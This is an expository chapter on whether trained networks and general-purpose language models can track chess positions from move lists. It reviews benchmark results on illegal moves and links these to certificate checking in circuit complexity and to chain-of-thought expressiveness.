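Walker and Lyons report separately how often the six-layer networks get the board, the rules (side to move, castling and en passant) and the counters right in the full random games. From these figures one can calculate how the errors overlap. The table gives shares of all positions in per cent:

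| Network | All labels right | Only counters wrong | Only board or rules wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| SLiCE | 73.5 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mamba-3 | 81.1 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 61.2 | 26.2 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

Counters alone account for 30 per cent of the transformer's failures, 42 per cent of SLiCE's, 58 per cent of Mamba-3's and 68 per cent of Gated DeltaNet's.

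Judging whether a move is legal doesn't require the move number, and the other counter matters only for draws. Without the counters, Mamba-3 gets 92.0 per cent of positions right, Gated DeltaNet 87.4, SLiCE 84.6 and the transformer 81.1. Gated DeltaNet moves from last place to second, which is also its rank on the shorter random games. Almost all the remaining errors are on the board. The rules labels are right between 97.5 and 99.9 per cent of the time, as expected, since a fixed number of simple checks can recover them.

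The paper does not give this split by length, so it doesn't show directly what went wrong after ply 400. The published figures still put some limits on what it could have been.

Gated DeltaNet's accuracy falls from 87 per cent at plies 160–180 to 13 per cent at plies 240–260. Since the games average 328 plies, at least 27 per cent of all positions come at ply 240 or later. If accuracy doesn't recover between the points in the table, the network fails at 87 per cent or more of these late positions, or at least 23.5 per cent of all positions. But it gets the board or rules wrong at only 12.6 per cent of all positions. Even if all those errors came after ply 240, at least 46 per cent of the late failures would involve only the counters. The true share is probably higher, because some of the board errors must come earlier.

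The number of wrong labels fits this too. Between plies 240 and 260, Gated DeltaNet averages 1.05 wrong labels per position and gets at least one label wrong in 87 per cent of positions, so at least two thirds of all positions must have exactly one wrong label. A misplaced piece usually makes two labels wrong, one for the square where it should be and one for the square where the network puts it. A wrong byte in a counter makes only one label wrong, but mistaking a rook for a queen does too, so this figure alone can't rule out the confusion that matters for the hardness proof.

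Unfamiliar numbers can't fully explain the transformer's errors. At plies 400 to 420 the high byte of each counter is still 0, as it is in nearly all the training data, so the network should get those two labels right. Only the other two counter labels could easily be wrong. The transformer gets about three labels wrong on average, so at least one of the errors probably concerns the board or the rules.

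The recurrent networks may have another problem in long games, because such networks often get worse on texts longer than those in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, suggest that the memory drifts into states that never occurred in training, so the rest of the network hasn't learned to read them. In one version of Mamba-2 trained on texts of 2,048 symbols, the spread of the numbers in the memory had almost doubled by symbol 8,192. Another 500 training steps, with each text starting from the memory left over from a different text, kept the predictions good up to 128,000 symbols.

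Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on chess. It would predict errors on the board as well as in the counters, but Gated DeltaNet's board is still right in 87.4 per cent of positions. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter could train a network without the counters and see whether the collapse remained. Adding long random games to the training data would not separate them, because it would give the networks practice with both large move numbers and late memory states.

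### What random play leaves untested

Random play removes some of the clues that help a reader identify pieces in human games. Promotions to a queen, rook, bishop and knight are four separate legal moves, so a random player chooses each equally often, while people nearly always choose a queen. Either side may also end up with several queens, so a reader can't assume there is only one.

But random play also makes queens quick to identify. On an empty board, a queen has an average of 14 moves along ranks and files and 8.75 along diagonals, so a random queen move is diagonal about 38 per cent of the time. The chance that a queen makes no diagonal move is about 9 per cent over five moves and less than 1 per cent over ten. A reader who sees only straight moves in a piece's last ten can call it a rook and will rarely be wrong, however many moves came before. In the shuffle with the rook and four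 queens, every move is straight, so this method fails completely.

The ranking of the networks also suggests that tracking these games doesn't require combining a long sequence of updates. Mamba-3 is the most accurate six-layer network on all three tests, although its rotations are a kind of update that can't track rearrangements of five objects, however many layers the network has. The transformer beats SLiCE on random games of human length, even though SLiCE's blocks can carry out such rearrangements in one step. A six-layer transformer can learn to follow sequences of only about 23 rearrangements of five objects, according to a formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experiments. The transformer here still gets the whole position right 80 per cent of the time after 160 to 180 random plies, which would be very unlikely if it had to combine every ply since the start.

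Richer updates helped, but the gains don't show which ability the networks were using. A memory that can rotate or mix its contents might be better at counting plies or at storing 64 squares without confusing them. Walker and Lyons don't report how often the networks mistook one kind of piece for another, and they give the split into board, rules and counters only for the main networks, not the simpler versions.

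They mention adversarial move sequences among the tests still to be done. The shuffle would be one such sequence, once captures and promotions had produced the row of a rook and four queens. The experimenter could then ask only for the label of a8, which leaves out the counters. If composition is the obstacle, Mamba-3 and the transformer should lose track of the rook as the number of swaps grows. Gated DeltaNet with the larger range of β could keep track of it, if training had taught it to use its updates that way.

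## General-purpose language models given a move list

Walker and Lyons trained their networks only to track a chess position. General-purpose language models such as GPT-4o and Claude learn mostly from ordinary text, and experimenters test them by asking questions. Some give the model only the moves, so it has to work out the position itself. Others show it the current position, usually as a FEN, and ask for a move.

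A test measures board tracking only if the model is given the moves without the current board. A model that can see the board can play legally without having followed the game, and an illegal move doesn't show that it lost track of the position. People often cite illegal moves in visible-board tests as evidence of failed tracking, so interpreting these results requires knowing what each model was shown.

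### Turning a game into a FEN

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) divided 10,000 Lichess games into five groups of 2,000 and cut all the games in a group to the same length, from 5 moves in the shortest group to 50 in the longest. They gave GPT-4o only the PGN move list of each shortened game and asked it to write the FEN of the final position.

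Each test plays four random legal plies from the position in the model's FEN and checks whether the same plies are legal from the true position. An answer's score is the share of these continuations that pass, so a correct FEN scores 1.

For example, after e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6, suppose the model's FEN is right except that White's knight is still on g1. White has 29 legal moves in the model's position, but only 21 of them are legal in the true one. The other eight are three moves by the misplaced knight, two by the pawn on f2, which the real knight blocks, and three queen moves that would land on f3 or pass through it. A random first move is therefore legal in the true position 72 per cent of the time. Black's replies are hardly affected, but White's second move has the same risk, so about half of the four-ply continuations are legal throughout.

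A single wrong character can also reduce the score to zero. If the FEN has w where it should have b, every continuation starts with the wrong player and fails. Edit distance, the measure that Feng and colleagues used for ChessGPT, would count this as one wrong character. Harang and colleagues found that the two measures agreed fairly well over all games (a rank correlation of 0.69), but within the groups the agreement weakened as games got longer and almost disappeared once scores were low. A FEN that looks similar to the correct one is therefore a poor guide to which moves are legal after a long game.

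GPT-4o's average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. Every correct FEN scores 1, so at most about 60 per cent of its answers could have been entirely right in the shortest games and 1.5 per cent in the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after 5 moves, so even its answers for long games were probably related to the moves played.

Harang and colleagues also write that the probability of a legal next move stays near one, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest score of 1.5 per cent. If each random ply had a 90 per cent chance of passing, four in a row would pass about 66 per cent of the time.

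GPT-4o gave much worse answers for longer games, but the fall doesn't show why. The moves were in standard notation, and nobody has shown that recovering the position from that notation requires composing permutations. A lack of layers is also an unlikely explanation, because Walker and Lyons trained a six-layer transformer that recovered 99.96 per cent of positions in human games from moves written only as squares.

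Some of the errors may come from writing the FEN rather than from following the game. A model that has tracked every piece correctly can still miscount a run of empty squares and shift the rest of the rank. Harang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to track the position, although a right one is strong evidence that it succeeded. They also warn that rewording the prompt or letting the model reason in steps could change the results substantially. Their scores are for one model from 2024 with one kind of prompt.

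### Shorter sequences and other moves-only tests

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is a set of 3,500 chess questions that includes three tracking tasks. The model receives a starting position as a FEN and then 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 single-ply moves in source–target notation, and it must write the resulting FEN.

The starting FEN identifies every piece, so the model needs to track the pieces through at most 15 plies. In the shuffle with the rook and four queens, that is enough for one swap. The tasks therefore test whether a model can update a position correctly, but not whether it can recover one after a long game. The same format could be used for a harder test that starts from the row with the rook and queens and continues for several hundred plies.

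*ChessQA* also includes tasks in which the model is given a position as a FEN and must list the pieces, the legal moves of one piece, or all the legal moves. These tasks can serve as controls. A model that does them correctly but gives the wrong position after 15 plies has trouble updating the board. If a model can't list the legal moves in a position it has been shown, its illegal moves elsewhere may have nothing to do with tracking. Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in every category of question, from the basic rules to judging which side is better.

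Wen and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, Cooper's PGN2FEN (2025), which is closer to Harang and colleagues' task. The model is given a game in standard notation from the beginning and has to write the FEN. Only an exact match counts. They report that the benchmark reveals failures to reconstruct the position over long sequences of moves. Like the exact-state scores in the previous section, exact-match scoring treats a FEN with one wrong counter the same as one with half the pieces missing.

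In *sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, a club player describes two games against an early chatbot, played by exchanging moves in text. In the first, the chatbot began attempting illegal moves at move 19. In the second, the player told it to repeat all the earlier moves at every turn, and it made no illegal moves before losing at move 28. Two games are too few to show that the repetition helped, and an illegal move could come from misjudging the rules rather than losing track of the board.

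The same difficulty affects any test in which models play whole games. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played more than 800 games against each other in four modes. To play a game, a model must follow the position, apply the rules and choose good moves. The result can be evidence about tracking only if the model isn't shown the board, and even then a loss may just reflect weak play.

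### Illegal moves with the board in view

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play chess and other games against each other. On every turn, the model receives the current position as a FEN and the list of moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. If its move is illegal, it receives only a message that the move was invalid and can try again, up to three times. After a fourth illegal attempt, it loses the game.

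Even with the FEN in view, a model can go wrong in several ways. Take the pinned knight from the section on piece letters. After d4 e6 Nd2 Bb4, the FEN is:

`rnbqk1nr/pppp1ppp/4p3/8/1b1P4/8/PPPNPPPP/R1BQKBNR w KQkq - 2 3`

Suppose a model playing White answers Ne4. The move is illegal because the bishop on b4 pins the knight on d2 to the king. The model may have placed all three pieces correctly but missed the pin. It may instead have misread the FEN group 1b1P4, where the first 1 stands for the empty square a4. Skipping that 1 would put the bishop on a4, where it pins nothing. Or the model may have used the move list instead of the FEN and left out Black's last move. Only this last error would be a failure of tracking, but all three lead to the same answer.

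A legal answer is just as ambiguous, since the model might have used the FEN, the moves or both. An experimenter could learn more by asking about the same position three times: with only the FEN, with only the moves, and with both. If errors increased with game length when the model had only the moves, but not when it had only the FEN, the extra errors would come from tracking the board.

*Game Arena* was built to compare playing strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested models available in February 2026 and had each pair play 40 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 122, on a scale where the lowest-rated model gets 0. These ratings depend on how good the moves are as well as whether they are legal. The platform counts retries separately, but for the reasons above, that count doesn't measure how well a model tracks the board.

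*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) normally gives the model no history to track, because it starts a new conversation for every ply and leaves out the earlier moves. The model can ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it takes ten turns without moving or fails three times in a row to give a valid response.

In one study, 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Failures to follow instructions ended an average of 71.9 per cent of games for models without special training in reasoning, and 24.4 per cent for models with it. Losing track of the board cannot explain these failures, because the models could check the board at any time and had no earlier moves to remember.

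Kolasani and colleagues then changed what two of the reasoning models received. The table gives their scores against the random opponent, with a win counted as one point and a draw as half:

| What the model could use | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board on request, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves on request, plus earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

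Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini did much worse, while o4-mini did better. Each score comes from only 30 games, so chance could account for a difference of 10 or 15 points. Adding the earlier moves raised both scores, but the board was still available, so this doesn't show that the models could have reconstructed it from those moves.

### When the legal moves are already listed

Some models give illegal answers even when the prompt lists every legal move. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave nine models 559 chess puzzles from Lichess. Each prompt contained the FEN and a list of all legal moves, and the model had to return one move from the list in a set format. One of the nine could only choose from the list, so it never gave an illegal answer. For the other eight, the share of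 illegal answers ranged from 0.2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 9.0 per cent for Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor.

Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can cause these illegal answers. These errors can't come from losing track of a game or from not knowing which moves are legal. Skill at chess also doesn't explain well why some models make more of them than others. GPT-4o Mini solved only 5.8 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 31.9 per cent for Muse Spark, yet it gave an illegal answer just 1.1 per cent of the time.

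A summary of another benchmark, ChessBench, shows how easily these causes get mixed up. A blogger who signs as jonathan had a Claude model write the summary and posted it on a York University website in July 2026 under the title *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026). The summary argues that language models make illegal moves because they "do not reliably preserve the actual game state". Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time without a list of legal moves and 73 per cent with one.

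If Opus was shown the board, the 8 per cent reflects trouble reading the position, applying the rules or writing the answer. If it wasn't, tracking may have been part of the problem, but the list of legal moves would have removed the need for both tracking and knowing the rules, so the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. Either way, 27 per cent of its moves were illegal even with the list, when it needed neither tracking nor the rules to choose a legal move.

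*ChessBench* (2026), a longer version of the summary, cautions that the result doesn't directly confirm that the model lacks a lasting record of the board. It still calls the benchmark's "coherence" score direct evidence that a model has lost track of the board. The score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, and o3 was fifth with 0.716.

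Because one illegal move makes a whole game count as a failure, a model can get scores like these even when nearly all its moves are legal. If a model makes 40 moves per game and its errors are independent, a coherence of 0.915 corresponds to about one illegal move in 450, and 0.716 to about one in 120.

### Models from autumn 2026

The most recent results also come from a visible-board test. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has language models play against each other and against chess programs of known strength. On each turn, the model receives the FEN, a drawing of the board in text characters, and the moves so far. The leaderboard records how often its first attempt at a move is legal. In mid-November 2026, the results for some of the newest models were:

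| Model | Reasoning setting | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | medium | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 61 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 9 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 4 | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 11 | 98.2% |

When current models are shown the board and given time to reason, they rarely attempt an illegal move. A model whose attempted moves are legal 99.5 per cent of the time would still attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 per cent of games, if it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent. Small differences between the models may be due to chance, because many entries are based on few games. For instance, Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting had played only one game and scored 98.0 per cent, equivalent to one illegal attempt in about 50 moves.

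The leaderboard had no results without reasoning for the models released since September. For several older ones it lists both:

| Model | Released | Without reasoning | High reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 93.1% (20 games) | 97.2% (38 games) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 93.2% (8 games) | 99.7% (30 games) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 97.5% (68 games) | 99.7% (62 games) |
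| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 96.1% (59 games) | 99.7% (39 games) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 90.1% (30 games) | 96.2% (17 games) |

Every model in the table made fewer illegal moves with reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the rate of illegal first attempts fell from 2.5 to 0.3 per cent. But more reasoning doesn't always help further. GPT-5.5 made legal moves 98.0 per cent of the time at its low reasoning setting and 96.8 per cent at its highest.

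Reasoning isn't always necessary for making legal moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a non-reasoning model from September 2023, made a legal first attempt 99.6 per cent of the time over 118 games, about as often as GPT-6 Astra. The prompt includes both the board and the move list, so the score doesn't show which the model used. It may have continued the game from the move list, much as the models trained on standard notation do.

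No moves-only results for the models of autumn 2026 seem to have appeared by early December. Their near-perfect scores with a visible board don't show how well they would do without one, and neither do GPT-4o's poor results from 2025. A current model might do far better than GPT-4o, especially if it can write out the position as it goes, which gives it more steps for the computation. If it can also run code, it could play the moves on a programmed board. A test of the model's own tracking would have to rule out running code and state how much the model may write before it answers.

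### Games beyond 100 moves

In the moves-only tests described above, Harang and colleagues stopped at 50 moves and *ChessQA* stopped at 15 plies. Harang and colleagues don't say whether a move means one player's turn or a turn by each player, so their longest games had either 50 or 100 plies. Both tests used games much shorter than the 300-ply game mentioned at the beginning and the 538-ply Belgrade game.

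*LLM Chess* ends every game after 100 moves by each side. Qwen2.5-Max's games came close to this limit, averaging 197 plies, but the model received the current board on every turn, so later moves required no more memory than the first. *Game Arena* uses the ordinary rules, under which a game can go past 100 moves, but it also provides the position in FEN, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

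Walker and Lyons have published their random games, which average 328 plies, with the true position after every ply. An experimenter could give a current model the moves from these games and ask what stands on a single square. Asking for one square instead of a whole FEN would avoid most formatting errors.

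## Game records that include the position after every move

The random games published by Walker and Lyons come with the true position after every ply, which lets a reader check each move on its own. Here is a short game in this form:

| Ply | Move | Position after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1` |
| 1 | e2e4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1` |
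| 2 | d7d5 | `rnbqkbnr/ppp1pppp/8/3p4/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq d6 0 2` |
| 3 | e4d5 | `rnbqkbnr/ppp1pppp/8/3P4/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 2` |
| 4 | d8d5 | `rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/3q4/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 3` |
| 5 | b1c3 | `rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/3q4/8/2N5/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKBNR b KQkq - 1 3` |
| 6 | d5a5 | `rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/q7/8/2N5/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKBNR w KQkq - 2 4` |

A link consists of two neighbouring positions and the move between them. To check link 4, a reader takes the position after ply 3, tests whether d8d5 is legal there, makes the move and compares the result with the next FEN. The queen captures the pawn on d5, it becomes White's turn, and the counters change to 0 and 3, so the link is valid. *GameCommBench* (2026), a test of machine-written game commentary, gives models one such link in each chess prompt, with both positions in FEN.

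### One false position

Suppose someone changes the queen on d5 to a rook in the position after ply 4:

`rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/3r4/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 3`

Link 4 now fails, because a queen left d8 and a rook can't have arrived on d5. Link 5 fails too, because b1c3 doesn't change the rook on d5, but the next FEN has a queen there.

A single false position doesn't always break two links. If the FEN after ply 3 had a white knight on d5 instead of a pawn, link 3 would fail, but link 4 would hold because the queen would capture the knight.

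A more careful forger would also change the later positions. If the record shows a rook instead of the queen on d5 after plies 4 and 5 and on a5 after ply 6, only link 4 of the six fails, since a rook can also move from d5 to a5. The last position is still wrong, and this affects which moves seem legal. If White continues with d2d4, Black's queen can capture the knight on c3, but a reader who relies on the forged position would call a5c3 illegal.

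### Why correct links are enough

Let P₀, …, Pₙ be the positions in the record and m₁, …, mₙ the moves. Write δ(P, m) for the position that results when someone plays m in P, defined only if m is legal there. Link i holds if

Pᵢ = δ(Pᵢ₋₁, mᵢ).

Let Qᵢ be the true position after i plies. If P₀ = Q₀ and every link holds, then every recorded position is correct. To see this, suppose Pᵢ₋₁ = Qᵢ₋₁. Then Pᵢ = δ(Pᵢ₋₁, mᵢ) = δ(Qᵢ₋₁, mᵢ) = Qᵢ, because a legal move in a given position has only one possible result. Repeating this step n times from P₀ = Q₀ shows that all the recorded positions are correct and that every move was legal.

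We can use the same reasoning to locate errors. If the starting position is correct and a later one is wrong, the first wrong position immediately follows a correct one, so playing the recorded move from that correct position will not produce the next recorded position.

Draws by repetition still need a separate check that compares positions, but for the 75-move rule one of the FEN's counters is enough.

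### Checking every link at once

A link involves one move and two boards, so a fixed number of gates can check the squares, the side to move and the special rights. Only the counters get longer as the game goes on. A circuit can add 1 to a binary number at fixed depth, because a digit changes exactly when all the lower digits are 1, which one AND gate can test. Checking a game of n plies takes n copies of the link check, a comparison of P₀ with the known starting position, and a final AND gate, so the whole check is in AC0.

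The same circuit works for the shuffle with the rook and four queens, again with the draw rules set aside. After its first two plies, the position is

`1qqqq3/r7/8/8/8/8/PP6/1K5k b - - 2 2`

and after c8c6 it is

`1q1qq3/r7/2q5/8/8/8/PP6/1K5k w - - 3 3`

A queen has moved from c8 to c6, and the rook is still on a7. A move would be just as easy to check after ten thousand swaps, because the FEN before each move shows which piece is the rook. To judge a8b7 at the end, the circuit only has to look up a8 in the last FEN.

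The writer of the record has to track the board to include those positions. Piece letters also depend on the writer's tracking, but they supply only a small part of the position. A fixed-depth circuit that could produce the positions from moves written only as squares could also solve the shuffle.

### What kind of certificate this is

In computer science, a certificate is a text that makes an answer easy to check. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the hardest of these problems, nobody knows a fast way to find the answer without a certificate.

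Anyone can replay 300 plies in 300 short steps, and a computer that checks the recorded positions one move at a time needs about as many. The positions reduce only the number of steps that must be done in sequence, which helps a computer that can check many moves at once. They also support either answer, because only one sequence of positions is correct and its last entry shows whether a8b7 is legal.

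The record closely resembles the tableau in the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem. By this theorem, every problem in NP can be translated into the question of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula. The tableau has a row for each step of a computation, and each row contains the machine's entire memory at that step. The formula is satisfied only if the first row matches the input, each later row follows from the one above, and the last row is accepting.

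Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2012), in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*, use a record of a machine's state after every step to show that AC0 circuits can check certificates for every problem in NP, a result they call folklore. Each step can change only three symbols, all near the machine's current place on its tape. Similarly, an ordinary chess move changes two squares, en passant three and castling four. Even for very weak circuits, checking can be much easier than solving. AC0 circuits can verify that given values satisfy a formula, even though they can't tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s (Krebs, Limaye and colleagues, 2013, *Small Depth Proof Systems*).

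### Proofs with even weaker circuits

Beyersdorff and colleagues then asked what is still possible with NC0 circuits, in which each output depends on a constant number of inputs. Such a circuit can't combine 300 test results into one yes-or-no answer, so they use a different kind of proof system. The circuit turns every possible proof into a true statement, and every true statement comes from at least one proof.

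For five objects, the true statements are the lists of rearrangements that bring everything back to where it began. The proof is a list of arrangements g₀, g₁, …, gₙ, where g₀ and gₙ are both the original order. From each neighbouring pair, the circuit computes the rearrangement that leads from one to the other, hᵢ = gᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢ. Doing all of these in order gives

g₀⁻¹g₁ · g₁⁻¹g₂ · … · gₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙ = g₀⁻¹gₙ,

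which changes nothing, whatever arrangements the proof contains.

Combining this circuit with the translation from the hardness proof also gives an NC0 circuit that produces chess games, all of them shuffles that end with the rook back on a8. The circuit doesn't need to track the rook because the proof already contains every arrangement.

A problem's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it has proofs of this kind. Composing rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete and has them, while the set of strings with exactly one 1 doesn't, although an AC0 circuit can easily recognise such a string. Krebs and colleagues show that circuit depth proportional to log log n, which grows extremely slowly, is enough for every regular language. Their proofs give the machine's state at both ends of the whole text, of each half, and so on down to single symbols. Where these states don't fit together, the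 circuit discards the details below that point and inserts a stored stretch of text that leads from one state to the other.

### The length of the record

A list of 300 source–target moves separated by spaces takes about 1,500 characters. The FEN for the starting position has 56 characters, and many others are slightly longer. If each FEN takes 60 characters plus a space, 300 of them take 18,300 characters, about twelve times as many as the moves.

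A game record takes less space if it includes the position only after every k plies. The checker must then replay each block of k moves between recorded positions, but it can still check all the blocks in parallel.

| Position recorded every | FENs in 300 plies | Added characters | Plies to replay in each block | Rounds if the checker combines moves in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ply | 300 | 18,300 | 1 | 0 |
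| 10 plies | 30 | 1,830 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 plies | 12 | 732 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 plies | 3 | 183 | 100 | 7 |
| 300 plies | 1 | 61 | 300 | 9 |

If k is the same for every game, the circuit's depth doesn't grow and the check remains in AC0. In the shuffle, this holds even if the gaps grow slowly with the length of the game. The rook can be on only five squares between swaps, so a gap of log₂ n swaps allows at most 5^(log₂ n) routes, or about n^2.32, and a circuit of polynomial size can test them all at once. But if the gaps grow in proportion to the length of the game, checking a gap is as hard as the original problem.

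### Spot checks, last positions and rival records

A forger needs only one false link, as the rook on a5 showed, so checking a few random links is a poor way to save time. If one of 300 links is false and a reader checks 30, the chance of missing it is 90 per cent. The reader would have to check 285 links to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Spot checks can work if the writer first puts the proof into a special format. Harsha (2004), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs*, studies probabilistically checkable proofs, for which a test needs to read only three bits. The format spreads the effect of an error, so a false proof fails many of the possible tests and a few random ones will probably expose it. The format also makes the proof longer, and Harsha's thesis is about keeping that growth small. A plain list of FENs does not spread the effect of an error this way, so a few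 random checks can easily miss one.

Adding only the final position to a list of moves doesn't make the record easier to check. If a fixed-depth circuit could verify a claimed final position of the shuffle, five copies of it could test the rook's five possible squares and find the correct one. The reader must therefore either track the board through every move or trust whoever supplied the position. Players trust the supplied position when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give them the FEN on every turn.

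A dispute between two complete records is much easier to settle. Suppose both start correctly and contain the same 300 moves but end with different positions. An arbiter compares the two positions after ply 150. If they match, the arbiter searches the second half in the same way, and otherwise the first. Nine comparisons are enough to find a ply where the records agree before the move and differ after it. The same move in the same position can't have two results, so checking that move shows that at least one record is false. If the arbiter knows that one record is correct, it must be the one that gives the right position after that move.

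The search finds the first difference if the records never agree again after they diverge. If they agree again and then diverge a second time, the search may find the later difference, which settles the dispute just as well.

### Restoring a position after an illegal move

Tournament players also sometimes have to restore an earlier position. Under FIDE's Article 7, if the players discover during a game that one of them has completed an illegal move by pressing the clock, they return to the position immediately before it. If nobody can determine that position, they continue from the last identifiable position before the error. The touch-move rule still applies to the replacement move.

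The rule cancels every later move, even those that were legal on the board in front of the players. The forged record shows why, because the links after ply 4 all hold but follow from a false position. If the starting position was incorrect, the players cancel the entire game and begin a new one. If they find a piece on the wrong square, for instance because someone knocked it over, they restore the position as they would after an illegal move.

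After a player's first illegal move, the opponent gets two extra minutes. A second illegal move loses the player the game, unless the opponent couldn't possibly give checkmate, in which case the game is a draw.

If the list of moves is complete and readable up to the error, the players can restore the position by replaying it. If some moves are missing, they may have to go back to an earlier position, but recording the position every 20 plies would limit the loss to 19 legal plies.

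### Positions that a model writes for itself

A language model can write the intermediate positions as it works through a game. Nobody guarantees that these positions are correct, but writing them gives the model more steps of computation.

Researchers call this kind of intermediate text a chain of thought. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs about what transformers can compute with a chain of thought typically have the transformer simulate another machine. The transformer carries out the machine's steps one at a time, and the symbols it writes store the machine's state and memory. A record with a FEN after every ply works the same way.

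*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates the number of written steps to computing time. In the notation of *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), which restates the result, TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). CoT(t(n)) contains those that a transformer can solve by writing that many symbols. The theorem says that

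TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)),

and that a Turing machine can solve everything in CoT(t(n)) in about t(n)² + n² steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

A Turing machine can replay a game in a number of steps proportional to the number of plies, because the board has a fixed size. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One transformer of fixed depth could therefore judge a move after a game of any length, even from bare squares, if it writes enough steps. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers that write only a logarithmic number of steps stay within TC0.

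These proofs assume an idealised form of attention, and they don't guarantee that training will find the method.

A model can sometimes write only part of the position. To judge a8b7 after the shuffle, for example, it only needs to write the rook's square after each swap, which takes 25 symbols for 300 plies.

Mistakes are a more practical problem. If a model writes each next position correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 300 plies without a mistake in about 5 per cent of games. This rises to about 74 per cent of games at 99.9 per cent accuracy and 97 per cent at 99.99 per cent accuracy. After one mistake, the final position may be wrong even if the model carries out every later move correctly. An ordinary chess program could find the first mistake by checking whether each move, played from the previous recorded position, produces the next one.

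In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a position and a move and asked for the next position, with partial credit for each correct rank. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 47.4 per cent with text diagrams of the board but only 3.9 per cent with FEN. The gap was smaller for larger models, but still substantial. When Qwen3-8B received a FEN, it often drew the board first and then reasoned from the drawing. FEN may be harder to update because it writes runs of empty squares as numbers. The move e2e4 changes 8 to 4P3 in one rank and PPPPPPPP to PPPP1PPP in another, while in a diagram a pawn and a dot change places.

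The best format depends on the model and the task. When Kolasani and colleagues replaced the usual board drawing with FEN, o4-mini's score against a random opponent rose from 73.3 to 95.0 per cent, while Grok 3 Mini's hardly changed. Each figure comes from 30 games, in which the models chose moves rather than writing the next position.

### Play with and without the board

The clearest comparison in chess comes from the ChessArena tests of Liu and colleagues. They asked models for a move in 1,000 positions, once with the current board and once with only the earlier moves, presented as a conversation. In neither case did the models receive a list of legal moves. The table shows how often their answers were legal:

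| Model | Reasoning model | Board shown | Earlier moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | yes | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | no | 64.2% | 75.3% |

All four reasoning models did much worse without the board. Liu and colleagues read the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both tried to reconstruct the position, which became especially difficult after more than 90 turns of conversation. Reasoning models' illegal moves tended to come after longer conversations than their legal moves. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), so some models may have reached the limit before finishing.

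The other three models did at least as well from the moves alone as they did with the positions included. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 mostly continued from the last move without rebuilding the board, which Liu and colleagues describe as closer to guessing. A legal answer is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the position.

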